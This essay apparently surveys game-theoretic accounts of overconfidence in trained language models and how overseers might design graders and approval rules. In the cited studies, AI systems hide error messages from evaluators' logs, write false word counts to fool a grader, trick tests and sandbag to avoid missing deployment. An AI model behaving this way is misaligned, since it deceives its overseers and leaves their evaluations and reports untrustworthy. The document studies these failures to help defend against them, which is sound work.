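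*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying by a message's accepted meaning and deception by how the audience interprets the message. In this example, "sure" on a hard question is a lie whether or not the grader is credulous, but it deceives only the credulous grader.

The claim that free messages carry nothing has exceptions. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) cites several models in which talk about more than one quantity changes what a sender can credibly say. Suppose the policy answers one easy and one hard question and reports only which answer it is surer about. The grader gives 0.9 to the favoured answer and 0.4 to the other, a total of 1.3 whichever one the policy names. The policy can't raise its total by lying, so the ranking can be informative in equilibrium. But an honest ranking earns no more than a reversed one, so training on these grades would neither encourage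 honest rankings nor correct dishonest ones. Evidence that the sender can't forge, or a reputation it could lose, would also change the result, but then talk is no longer entirely free.

Cheap talk alone predicts that reports lose information, but not that they become overconfident. A policy that says "unsure" on every question can also be in equilibrium, if the grader reads "unsure" as 65% and "sure" as no higher. Since the words affect the reward only through how the grader reads them, and the grader learns their meaning from use, the theory doesn't determine which word the policy ends up using. Explaining why models tend to sound too confident rather than uselessly modest requires the words to have some fixed meaning that part of the audience keeps believing.

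### Credulous graders and costly lies

Credulous listeners provide that fixed meaning. In the running example, a credulous grader gives "sure" 0.5 more reward than "unsure". Any other grader can favor "unsure" by at most 0.5, which happens if they read the two words exactly backwards. So once more than half the graders are credulous, "sure" gets a higher average reward whatever the rest believe, and always saying "sure" is the only equilibrium. A frozen reward model that learned from people who trusted a confident tone behaves like a wholly credulous grader for as long as developers keep using it.

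Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, analyse audiences of this mixed kind. Their main example is a financial analyst who recommends a stock to some investors who believe the recommendation literally and others who allow for the analyst's bias. Suppose that a share *c* is credulous, that the true value is *t*, and that the analyst wants the average response to be *t* + *b*. If the sophisticated investors work out *t* correctly, the analyst's message *m* must satisfy

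*cm* + (1 − *c*)*t* = *t* + *b*, which gives *m* = *t* + *b*/*c*

With *b* = 0.1 and half the investors credulous, every message is 0.2 too high. The sophisticated investors subtract 0.2 and learn the exact value, while the credulous ones are wrong by 0.2. If only a tenth are credulous, the inflation rises to 1.0, because the analyst has to mislead a smaller group by more to move the average. Making some investors more sceptical can therefore make the messages more extreme and leave those who are still credulous worse off.

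This equilibrium preserves all the information, but it requires a scale with no upper limit. A stock price can always be higher, whereas a stated probability stops at 100%. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyzes a scale with a ceiling. In its model, bigger lies hurt the sender more, perhaps because of random audits, the effort of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. The same mathematics covers credulous receivers, since a message that moves them too far also hurts a sender with a limited bias.

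Kartik proves that claims then cannot fully reveal senders' values in any equilibrium where senders with higher values never make lower claims than senders with lower values. Each sender must exaggerate to avoid being taken for someone with a lower value, and eventually there are no higher claims left. In the equilibria he focuses on, senders with low values reveal themselves through inflated but distinct claims, and everyone above a cutoff claims the maximum.

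His quadratic example shows how large the distortion can be. Let the bias be 0.3 and the lying cost be 0.3 times the squared size of the lie. Solving his equations gives a cutoff of about 0.24:

| True probability | Claim | How the receiver reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| just below 0.24 | 0.79 | just below 0.24 |
| anything above 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.62 on average |

The receiver expects senders to exaggerate and corrects for it, so nobody is fooled. But an honest sender would suffer, because the receiver would read a truthful report of 0.48 as 0.10. Honesty is therefore unstable, even though every sender dislikes lying.

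Lying costs still help at a bias of 0.3, where cheap talk conveys nothing. Kartik's result implies that some information gets through once the cost coefficient exceeds 0.05, and that reports approach the truth as the cost grows without limit. If the sender always wants to seem as high as possible, everyone claims the maximum as the cost shrinks towards zero, and the reports become worthless. This last case is the closest match to a policy whose only payoff is an unverifiable grade.

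Bertomeu's model suggests that even a very small penalty for misreporting could make reports informative. Each sender has a private reference point, such as the output of an internal valuation model, and is penalized for reporting something different. As the penalty shrinks but stays above zero, some equilibria come close to revealing everything, although the reports become more and more inflated. If the scale has a ceiling, senders can still bunch at the top. A language model's internal confidence might serve as such a reference point, but only if training penalized departures from it, and an unverifiable grade doesn't do that.

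### Human feedback from partial observations

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem in a setting closer to actual training. It looks at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns to predict people's choices between pairs of outputs. In the paper's setup, the policy has access to everything that happens, but the human evaluator sees only part of it.

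In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The evaluator reads a log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it by adding a short instruction to the command. The evaluator dislikes a hidden failure more than a visible one, by an amount *r*. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability *h* to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − *h* to it not having tried.

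| After the drivers are in place | True value | Log entry for CUDA | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | success | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | −4 | error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −4 − *r* | none | 1 − *h*(5 + *r*) |
| Agent stops without trying | 1 | none | 1 − *h*(5 + *r*) |

Hiding a failure looks better than logging it whenever 1 − *h*(5 + *r*) is above −4, or

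*h* < 5 / (5 + *r*)

With *r* = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that an empty log hides a failure would still prefer it to an error message, because the error message leaves no doubt that the installation failed. If half of all installations succeed and *h* = 0.5, the policy that hides errors looks worth 4.5 to the evaluator but is actually worth 3, while the policy that logs them is worth 3.5.

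A second case resembles the choice between guessing and saying "I don't know". If CUDA would install less than a third of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. Lang and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF never selects this policy if the installation has any chance of success, however suspicious or trusting the evaluator is. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, whereas attempting the installation and hiding any error produces that log only when the installation fails, and a visible success otherwise. With a 10% chance of success and *h* = 0.9, stopping looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator. Training then favours attempting the installation without hiding errors, which is worth −2.5 on average, over stopping, which is actually worth 1.

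Two definitions cover these cases. Let *J* be a policy's true expected value and *J*_obs its expected value as the evaluator judges it. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates what happened, counting only overestimates, and *E*⁻ the same for underestimates. Compared with a reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher *E*⁺ and a higher *J*_obs.
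- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower *E*⁻ and a lower *J*.

Deceptive inflation describes the hidden errors. Overjustification describes the open but hopeless installation attempt, which keeps the evaluator from forming a false suspicion but gives up too much to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition includes an intention to mislead.

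Their main theorem compares a policy that is truly optimal but doesn't look optimal with one that looks optimal but isn't. The second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

*E*⁺ − *E*⁻ = *J*_obs − *J*

The second policy has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J*, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

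The theorem therefore classifies failures without showing that they will occur. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that the evaluator has a fixed belief about what lies behind each observation and prefers outputs in proportion to their expected value, with some noise. Lang and colleagues call the last assumption optimistic, because real people are less consistent.

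A better way of choosing between outputs wouldn't always help. In another of their examples, the best action usually looks the same to the evaluator as a second action, but occasionally produces the same outcome as a third, which looks different. If the evaluator rewards the shared appearance more, the policy chooses the second action, which always looks that way. If the evaluator rewards the third action's outcome more, the policy chooses the third action. No pattern of feedback selects the best action, for the same reason that no *s*(*m*) can make the best report depend on *p*.

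In small experiments, Lang and colleagues simulated the evaluator, used every pair of the eight possible event sequences, and computed the best policy for the learned reward. In the CUDA example, behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted. In a second example, about how much detail to log, the prediction held in all but four cases. When they gave the reward-learning algorithm a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, it found the optimal policy in three of four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. The results confirm the algebra, but the experiments involved no language model or real person. The researchers also supplied the evaluator's beliefs in advance, whereas a developer would have to estimate them.

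Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out agents that describe their own results, but their definitions apply to stated confidence if the report counts as part of what the evaluator observes. Always saying "sure" to a credulous grader is then deceptive inflation, because it raises *J*_obs from 0.65 to 0.9 and *E*⁺ from 0 to 0.25 compared with honest reporting. The theorem doesn't cover this case if *J* counts only right answers, because both policies are then worth 0.65 and neither is truly worse. It applies only if the developer values honest reports in their own right.

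Lang and colleagues also note that *J*_obs equals *J* if the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. In the running example, such a grader would read "sure" as 0.9 from the honest policy and as 0.65 from the one that always says it. Both policies would average 0.65, so switching from one to the other would gain nothing, even briefly. This removes the reward for inflation but still doesn't favour honesty. The grader would also have to know how each candidate policy uses its words before grading it, an assumption Lang and colleagues call unrealistic.

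### Effort and what the evaluation leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue more broadly that any optimised AI agent will neglect whatever its evaluation doesn't cover, regardless of the training method. Their model adapts work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that employees with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure.

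An output has *N* dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, clarity and honesty about uncertainty, and the evaluation covers *K* < *N* of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all *N*, with diminishing returns on each. A number *λ* between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, rather than values it has absorbed from the developer. The agent gives an evaluated dimension a weight of *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*, where *r* is the dimension's reward and *w* is its true importance, and gives an unevaluated dimension a weight of only (1 − *λ*)*w*.

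Suppose accurate answers and honest confidence are equally important, but the grader can evaluate only accuracy. If *r* = *w* = 1, *λ* = 0.5, and quality is the square root of effort, the weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for honest confidence. With these weights, the best division of effort is 80% on accuracy and 20% on honest confidence. Total quality is about 5% lower than with the 50-50 split the developer would want.

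Wang and Huang's axioms, which they say no alignment researcher should find deniable, don't quite yield their conclusion. The second axiom requires only that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does. A grader could meet this requirement by giving a single score equal to the developer's true objective, the weighted sum of all *N* qualities. Then *K* = 1, which is less than *N*, but an agent that maximises the score does exactly what the developer wants. The distortion comes from a later assumption, that the unevaluated dimensions add nothing to the agent's reward. In reply to a related objection, Wang and Huang say that one score can steer behaviour in only one direction, but this does no harm if the direction is right. The real difficulty is that a grader who can't check an answer has no way to compute such a score.

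Their second main result concerns agents that use tools. If every pair of tools can interact, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and twenty create at least 210, so evaluation covers a shrinking share unless its budget grows as fast. They conclude that the distortion must keep growing, but in the square-root example with many equal dimensions, the loss falls from 5.7% when the evaluation covers a third of them to 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. It falls because the agent's absorbed values guide nearly all its effort at such low coverage. The conclusion would hold if the rewards on the covered dimensions grew as coverage shrank, but the axioms don't require that.

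The "equilibrium" in the title is also an optimum in the sense used earlier, because the agent responds to a fixed evaluation, and no grader adapts to the agent.

The effort model explains why a policy might neglect its confidence reports better than it explains why a policy would inflate them. Working out how likely an answer is to be right may take computation, so a policy could skimp on it if nobody grades the result. But saying "sure" takes the same effort as saying "unsure", so a limited budget gives no reason to prefer it. Wang and Huang's account of flattery explains inflation better. They predict that an agent will overinvest in an evaluated quality when the evaluation rewards it more than the developer values it, as when raters prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one. A confident tone fits this description if raters reward it and can't check whether the confidence is justified.

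## Third view: overconfidence comes from what a confident report buys

A grader who checks every answer and uses a proper scoring rule may still get inflated reports if a confident report also earns the agent something besides its score. An agent that claims it will succeed may get permission to act without review, a user may give it the task, or a developer may choose it over a more hesitant model. The third view attributes overconfidence to this second reward. Better checks and larger penalties give the agent more to lose by inflating its reports, but they don't remove the reward.

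On a hard question in the running example, reporting 0.9 instead of an honest 0.4 adds 0.25 to the expected Brier penalty. If the higher report also gets the policy permission worth 0.3 on the same scale, the policy has a net gain of 0.05, even though the grader makes no mistakes.

### A score plus a prize

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, modelled experts whose payoff is the score for their forecast plus the value to them of the decision it triggers. In one example, a mayor planning a ceremony will rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the true chance is just below the threshold, the forecaster can report a slightly higher one, lose very little accuracy and get the hall booked.

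Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, apply this payoff to the oversight of AI agents. Suppose a policy proposes an action that will succeed with probability *p*, and reports *r*. An overseer approves the action with probability *q*(*r*), which is the approval rule. Let *g* be the value of approval to the policy, measured in the same units as its accuracy score. Under the Brier score, and leaving out a term that the report can't affect, the expected payoff is

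*g* *q*(*r*) − (*r* − *p*)²

An honest report makes the second term zero, but small departures from honesty cost almost nothing. Reporting 0.01 too high costs 0.0001. If the chance of approval rises steadily with the report, the gain is proportional to 0.01 itself, so a small enough inflation always pays. Where the rule is smooth, the best report below the ceiling of 1 satisfies

*r* = *p* + *g* *q*′(*r*) / 2

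For example, if the overseer approves with probability equal to the report and *g* = 0.09, the policy adds 0.045 to every report, up to the ceiling. Doubling the weight on accuracy halves *g* and so halves the inflation, but no finite weight removes it.

### Why the best approval rule distorts reports

The overseer could easily undo an inflation of 0.045 on every report by subtracting it, but the rule that produces it is a poor way to choose actions. Suppose the overseer gains 6 from a success, loses 4 from a failure, and gets 0 from declining. Approval then has positive expected value when *p* is above the break-even probability of 0.4. The overseer wants to approve every action above 0.4 and none below it, yet the linear rule approves an action with a 20% chance of success nearly a quarter of the time.

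Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no linear rule can reject every bad action and still approve good ones. If a report below 0.4 had any chance of approval, a policy whose true probability was that number could report it honestly and sometimes get a bad action approved. The rule must therefore give zero approval to every report below 0.4. A straight line that is zero over a whole interval is zero everywhere, so a linear rule that rejects all the bad actions also rejects all the good ones. The rule that sorts actions best has to bend or jump, and by choosing it the overseer gives the policy a reason to misreport.

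The overseer can plan for this distortion. Keep *g* at 0.09, and suppose the overseer approves every report at or above some bar. A bar of 0.4 would fail, because raising a report to 0.4 pays whenever (0.4 − *p*)² is below 0.09. Every action with more than a 10% chance of success would get through. The overseer should instead choose the bar *r*₀ at which a policy with a probability of exactly 0.4 gains nothing by inflating:

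(*r*₀ − 0.4)² = 0.09, which gives *r*₀ = 0.7

| True probability | Cost of reporting 0.7 or more | Best report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1600 | 0.30 | declined |
| 0.39 | 0.0961 | 0.39 | declined |
| 0.41 | 0.0841 | 0.70 | approved |
| 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.70 | approved |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | approved |

The policy reports 0.7 for every action between 0.4 and 0.7, and reports *p* honestly for the rest. The overseer still makes the same decisions it would make if it could see *p*. Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve and prove that it sorts actions perfectly under any strictly proper score, provided the prize isn't too large. The bar doesn't depend on how common good and bad actions are.

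The overseer has to commit to the bar in advance. A report of 0.5 is above break-even, so it looks good enough to approve, but if the overseer began accepting it, the policy would send it for every action with more than a 20% chance of success. This setup differs from the lying-cost models of the second view in two ways. The overseer makes a commitment, while the receiver in those models only interprets messages, and the penalty for lying comes from the accuracy score itself.

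Perfect sorting doesn't require a sharp cutoff. In the example, the rule would still sort perfectly if the chance of approval rose in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.7. That is a slope of 20/3, and Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule with a lower maximum slope can sort perfectly. If the maximum slope is slightly lower, the loss is small, because near this limit it grows with the cube of the shortfall.

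### When approval is worth too much

The bar can't go above 1. If a policy's true probability of success is 0.4, claiming certainty lowers its expected score by (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, so no bar can separate good actions from bad ones once approval is worth more than 0.36. If *g* = 0.5, even a bar of 1 lets through every action with more than about a 29% chance of success.

The overseer can then approve only some of the reports that claim certainty. Approving them with probability 0.36/0.5 = 0.72 brings the expected prize back to 0.36. The policy claims certainty for every action above 0.4 and reports honestly below that, so the overseer approves no bad actions but rejects 28% of the good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this is the best rule among those that reject almost every bad action. They leave open whether the overseer could do better by approving some bad actions.

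A developer who controls the score could also double the weight on accuracy, which would reduce *g* from 0.5 to 0.25 and allow a bar of 0.9. Another option is the logarithmic score, which sets no upper limit on the prize because claiming certainty risks an infinite penalty.

All of this requires the overseer to know *g*. With the bar at 0.7, the policy gets approval whenever *p* is at least 0.7 − √*g*. If approval is actually worth 0.16 to the policy, the cutoff falls to 0.3 and the overseer approves bad actions. If it is worth 0.04, the cutoff rises to 0.5 and the overseer misses good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma note that *g* depends on how the agent was trained, and that their model covers a single interaction with one yes-or-no outcome. Estimating *g* is probably the hardest part in practice, because a developer can read the weights in a reward function but not what a trained policy favours.

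### Who still relies on the number

The inflated report doesn't hurt an overseer who uses it only to approve or decline, but it can hurt anyone else who takes it at face value. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a clinician who reads a triage score that was also used to grant approval. Inflation also causes trouble when someone averages forecasts that all err in the same direction, or when an insurer bases a premium on the reported risk.

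Suppose true probabilities in the example are spread evenly. Actions reported at exactly 0.7 then succeed only 55% of the time. A second user who wants at least a 60% chance of success would accept all of them, although two thirds fall short. If she learns the 55% rate, she can correct her overall expectation, but she can't recover the individual probabilities, because actions with true probabilities of 0.41 and 0.69 are both reported as 0.7.

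Outcomes eventually reveal the inflation, but small amounts take a long time to detect. After *n* outcomes, chance alone typically moves the observed success rate by up to about 0.5/√*n*. This noise must be smaller than *d* to detect an inflation of size *d*, so *n* must be on the order of 1/*d*². By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, about 6/*d*² outcomes are enough to tell an honest success rate from one that is lower by *d*, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. That means 67 outcomes for an inflation of 0.3, 600 for 0.1 and 60,000 for 0.01. Lovén and Tarkoma cite a matching lower bound, so a better test can't avoid the 1/*d*² growth.

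The overseer may be able to detect the inflation sooner from the reports themselves. In the example, no reports fall between 0.4 and 0.7, and many are exactly 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma show that when many agents report at once, a statistical test could detect such a cluster, as long as the overseer knows what an honest distribution would look like. The overseer still couldn't tell which reports of 0.7 are honest.

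### Charging for the prize or removing it

Boutilier lets the expert benefit from the decision but subtracts the value of that benefit from the expert's pay. Each time the mayor rents the hall, she would deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the booking. He proves that a payment makes honesty optimal exactly when it equals a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. For the AI overseer, this means deducting *g* for each approval. Lovén and Tarkoma find that the deduction makes reports honest but doesn't improve decisions when an approval bar could already separate good cases from bad ones perfectly. The deduction is useful mainly when someone else needs the reported number.

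The deduction has to be accurate, because a small error in it can leave a noticeable error in the report. If a developer deducts 0.08 for an approval worth 0.09, a reward of 0.01 remains, and under the Brier score the policy may still misreport by up to 0.1. Boutilier derives general bounds in which the possible misreport grows with the square root of the uncertainty about the approval's value. A developer also can't deduct rewards that come from outside training, such as users preferring a confident model.

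Keeping the approval rule secret is cheaper but less effective, since an expert who roughly knows the threshold still gains by exaggerating near it. Boutilier also suggested in a brief remark that randomised decisions could restore honesty. Lovén and Tarkoma's results suggest otherwise. If the score is smooth and strictly proper and there is no charge, the expert will be honest in every case only if all reports have the same chance of approval.

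If the chance of approval is constant, the score is the only reward that depends on the report, and honesty is optimal. Lovén (2026), in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, proves a version of this for an agent that reports how well informed it is, and acknowledges that the result follows from classical theory. The paper's new result is a computer-assisted bound on one kind of misreporting in a stylised geometric model. The bound holds when the overseer scores two to four dimensions of the outcome, fails for some scoring rules at five, and failed for every rule tested at six and seven. Lovén excludes rewards other than the score, so the paper describes the situation after those rewards have been removed and offers no way to remove them.

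The drawback is that an overseer who ignores the report can't use it to choose actions. Approval would have to depend on something else, such as independent tests or a record of past outcomes. Another option is to ask the policy for a second report that is rewarded only for honesty.

### Confessions as a separate report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with such a second report. After answering a user, the model writes a "confession" in response to a system message. The confession lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a task can earn a reward for admitting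 it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including cheating on tests, breaking instructions and inventing facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, this figure seems to be a share of all runs, including those with nothing to confess. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of the runs, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. The experiment was small, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept.

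A model could learn to fool the honesty grader too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it earns more reward on average by tricking them. If it denies this in its confession, it might fool the honesty grader half the time. It could instead show exactly how it tricked the tests, and if that evidence convinces the grader more than half the time, the honest confession has the higher expected reward.

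One experiment tested this with a grader that was bad at counting. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, which fooled the grader more and more often. The same grader also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. A confession that points to a particular sentence is much easier to check, even for a grader that counts badly.

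This is close to verifiable disclosure, since the model supplies evidence that the grader can check. The confession grader has no labels for whether the model really followed its instructions, but it can check a claim against the answer and notice if the confession leaves out an instruction. A statement such as "I'm 60% sure of this date" is much harder to check. The grader can reward the model for mentioning its uncertainty, but unless it can find out the date, it can't tell whether 60% was more accurate than 90%. The confession then has the same problem that the second view describes.

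The failures that OpenAI reports fit this limit. When the model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession training may therefore do more to reveal shortcuts the model can identify than to correct sincere overconfidence about facts. OpenAI's main result concerns violations of instructions and doesn't measure whether stated probabilities match accuracy.

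A later training run made the model more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure, when it had misbehaved. But the results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). According to the prompt, a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below that score. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the questions in the confession honestly and still leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

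Separating the two rewards during training doesn't keep them separate afterwards. OpenAI also wants to use confessions to monitor models in deployment. If developers then choose the model that confesses least, or block a task whenever a model admits uncertainty, a model can again gain approval by confessing to nothing.

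## Fourth view: a trained model is not a player in a game

The first three views assume that training will lead the policy to whichever report gets the highest reward. On the fourth view, that assumption is often unsafe. A player in a game has beliefs about the other side, compares its options and picks the best one, whereas a policy is a model that learned to imitate human text and then had its weights adjusted according to past grades. Its reports may be habits that don't follow anyone's payoffs very closely, and the equilibrium of the game would then predict them poorly.

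### Shaped by grades without wanting them

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Two notions of a goal* and *When is reward ever the optimization target* both discuss this claim. During training, the algorithm uses reward to adjust the weights, which makes the computations behind a highly rewarded output more likely to recur. This process does not require the policy to represent the reward or seek it. Turner compares it to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants without making descendants the aim of most human choices.

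Suppose a policy answers a history question, reports that it is "sure" and gets a grade of 0.9. The report might have come from a habit of imitating encyclopedias or agreeing with the user, or from an estimate of what this grader rewards. All three produce the same report and earn the same grade under this grader, so training strengthens whichever one was active. If a new grader rewards hedged answers, only the policy that estimates what the grader rewards would be expected to start hedging before further training.

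*When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a dispute between Turner and the writer known as Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. They disagree partly about which algorithms matter. Turner's argument was mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of outputs, and it is harder to apply to systems that search for plans with high reward. Turner has also accepted that language models learn about reward during pretraining, so reinforcement could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

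Overconfidence doesn't depend much on whether a trained model is a player in a game. The first three views require only that the policy ends up giving the reports that get the highest grades. Selection on grades can produce such a policy without the model having any goal, as it did in the urns, and the policy will look strategic on the questions it trained on. Whether training produces it depends on details of the update that equilibrium analysis leaves out.

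### How quickly a policy switches between two reports

Suppose a policy says "sure" on a hard question with probability *x* and "unsure" with probability 1 − *x*. One adjustable number *θ* sets these probabilities through *x* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*)). Let Δ be the average grade for "sure" minus the average grade for "unsure". The expected grade is then *x*Δ plus a constant. A policy-gradient step moves *θ* in proportion to the slope of the expected grade, with a learning rate *η*:

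change in *θ* = *η* *x*(1 − *x*)Δ

The slope of *x* against *θ* is also *x*(1 − *x*), so a small step changes the probability by about

change in *x* = *η* *x*²(1 − *x*)²Δ

The grades determine which way *x* moves, but its speed also depends on how often the policy already sends each message. With the credulous grader from the running example, Δ is 0.5. If *η* = 1, one step raises *x* by about 0.03 when the policy sends "sure" half the time, and by only 0.00005 when it sends "sure" 1% of the time.

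The next table compares this grader with the earlier one, which checks answers and gives 1 for a right "sure", 0 for a wrong "sure" and 0.5 for "unsure". On hard questions, the policy is right 40% of the time, so the checking grader gives "unsure" an average of 0.1 more than "sure". Each cell shows roughly how many steps it takes for the report with the higher average reward to make up half of all reports on hard questions.

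| Starting share of the better-paid report | Credulous grader ("sure" earns 0.5 more) | Checking grader ("unsure" earns 0.1 more) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 130 |
| 1% | 220 | 1,080 |
| 0.1% | 2,030 | 10,130 |

Honest reporting is optimal under the checking grader, but a policy that starts by hedging on one hard question in a thousand needs about 10,000 steps before it hedges on half of them. If training stops sooner, the policy is still overconfident even though nothing is wrong with the scoring rule.

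These figures use the exact slope, but real algorithms estimate it from sampled outputs. If the policy outputs "unsure" on one hard question in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples contain no example of it. The algorithm then has no grade for "unsure" to compare with the grades for "sure".

Developers also commonly penalise a policy for drifting away from the model it started as. If the penalty is *β* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of "sure" by e^(Δ/*β*). Let *β* = 0.1 and suppose the report with the higher reward starts at 1%. Under the credulous grader, the best policy reports "sure" 60% of the time. Under the checking grader, it reports "unsure" only 2.7% of the time, however long training lasts, because the reward for honesty is too small to overcome the strong starting habit of reporting "sure".

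A trained model also differs from a player because the same weights affect its answers to many questions. A player can choose one message for easy questions and another for hard ones. Suppose a single *θ* governs both, because the policy hasn't learned to connect a question's difficulty with its wording. Under the checking grader, "sure" earns 0.4 more on easy questions and 0.1 less on hard ones, an average advantage of 0.15. Training therefore leads to "sure" on every question, which scores 0.65, although honesty would score 0.70. None of the first three views explains this overconfidence, because the grader checks everything, the rule favours honesty, and a confident report earns no bonus.

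Selection on grades therefore gives the predicted result when the policy sends both reports often enough for training to compare them, when it can vary the report with the kind of question, and when the difference in grades is large compared with any penalty for drift. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) supports the first condition. It shows that simple reinforcement learners reach dominant strategies if their relative learning rates are uniform across all actions. This can happen if the learner also gets feedback on what the actions it didn't take would have earned.

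A developer could approximate this by grading every answer twice, once labeled "sure" and once labeled "unsure". The report that the model rarely gives would then always get a grade, though an ordinary policy-gradient step toward it would still be small. If the grader readily believes claims of confidence, the extra comparisons would only make the model learn to overstate its confidence sooner.

### Getting stuck in a poor convention

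If the grader also adapts, the two sides can settle into a way of using words that serves neither. A report the policy never sends gets no grades, so training can't bring it back. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) cites a 2008 result by Christina Pawlowitsch, in which an evolutionary process gets stuck in an inefficient language even though sender and receiver want the same thing.

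Occasional random experiments can break such a pattern. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the sender is a Q-learner, which keeps a table of how much reward each message has brought in each state and mostly sends the best one. The receiver responds optimally to the sender's current behavior. Suppose the sender starts by babbling, then by chance uses one message slightly more often when the state is 0.8. The receiver now chooses a slightly higher action after that message. This helps the sender at 0.8 and hurts it at 0.2, so it uses the message more at 0.8 and less at 0.2, which makes the message even more informative.

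With 21 states and no conflict of interest, every simulation that started from babbling ended with at least 98% of the possible gain from communication, which matches a lower bound that Calvano and colleagues prove. No simulation reached 100%, even when the sender started out fully honest. Because the sender sometimes sends messages at random, the receiver treats each one with some caution. The sender then does better by exaggerating to offset that caution, even though both sides want the same action. As a result, states near the ends of the scale share messages.

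The update rule behind these results also makes a message's growth depend on how often the sender uses it, but the factor is *x*(1 − *x*) instead of the *x*²(1 − *x*)² in the policy-gradient example. Rare messages therefore recover faster than in that example. The sender also sends every message at some minimum rate. A language model can produce far more than 21 messages, so experimenting uniformly among them would mostly produce nonsense. But it starts with an advantage because it has learned phrases such as "I'm not sure" from human text, and it may use them often enough for grading to affect them.

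The starting point matters a lot when several conventions are stable. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) tested four learning algorithms on games with two sender types, two signals and two actions. One was PPO, a policy-gradient method that developers also use on language models. All four reliably reached an equilibrium when it was unique and strict, meaning that every alternative choice is worse. In two of the three kinds of game with several strict equilibria, they also reliably reached one, and the starting point determined which. In the third kind, where both types sent the same signal in every pure equilibrium, some runs reached none.

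Signals in these games can affect payoffs directly, so the results don't automatically transfer to cheap talk. Cheap-talk theory doesn't determine whether a policy ends up always saying "sure" or always saying "unsure", but these results suggest why it would be "sure". A pretrained model and a grader who reads English both start from the ordinary meanings of the words, and with those meanings "sure" earns more, so the policy drifts toward it.

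The algorithms did much worse on an equilibrium in which one sender type has to randomise in exact proportions. PPO and two other algorithms never reached it in 50 runs from either set of starting points. Predictions that depend on a policy mixing reports in exact proportions deserve less trust than predictions that it will settle on one report.

### A grader who doesn't respond

Equilibrium analysis doesn't apply to a training run with a frozen reward model. The relevant policy is the one that scores best against a fixed rule, and for the credulous grader that policy is to say "sure" every time.

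This objection corrects the second view but doesn't make overconfidence less likely. A fixed grader is easier for a learner to deal with than one that is also learning. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) points out that existing results guarantee that the kind of learner it studies finds an optimal policy if its rewards depend only on its own actions. The guarantee no longer holds when another learner is changing the rewards.

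Once developers retrain the reward model, the outcome may depend on how quickly each side adapts. The receiver in Calvano and colleagues' model is always up to date, but they conjecture that a receiver who lags behind would worsen the outcome. The sender would keep adjusting to responses that had already changed, and its messages could become more and more extreme or collapse into babbling. A reward model that developers retrain once every few months lags in this way.

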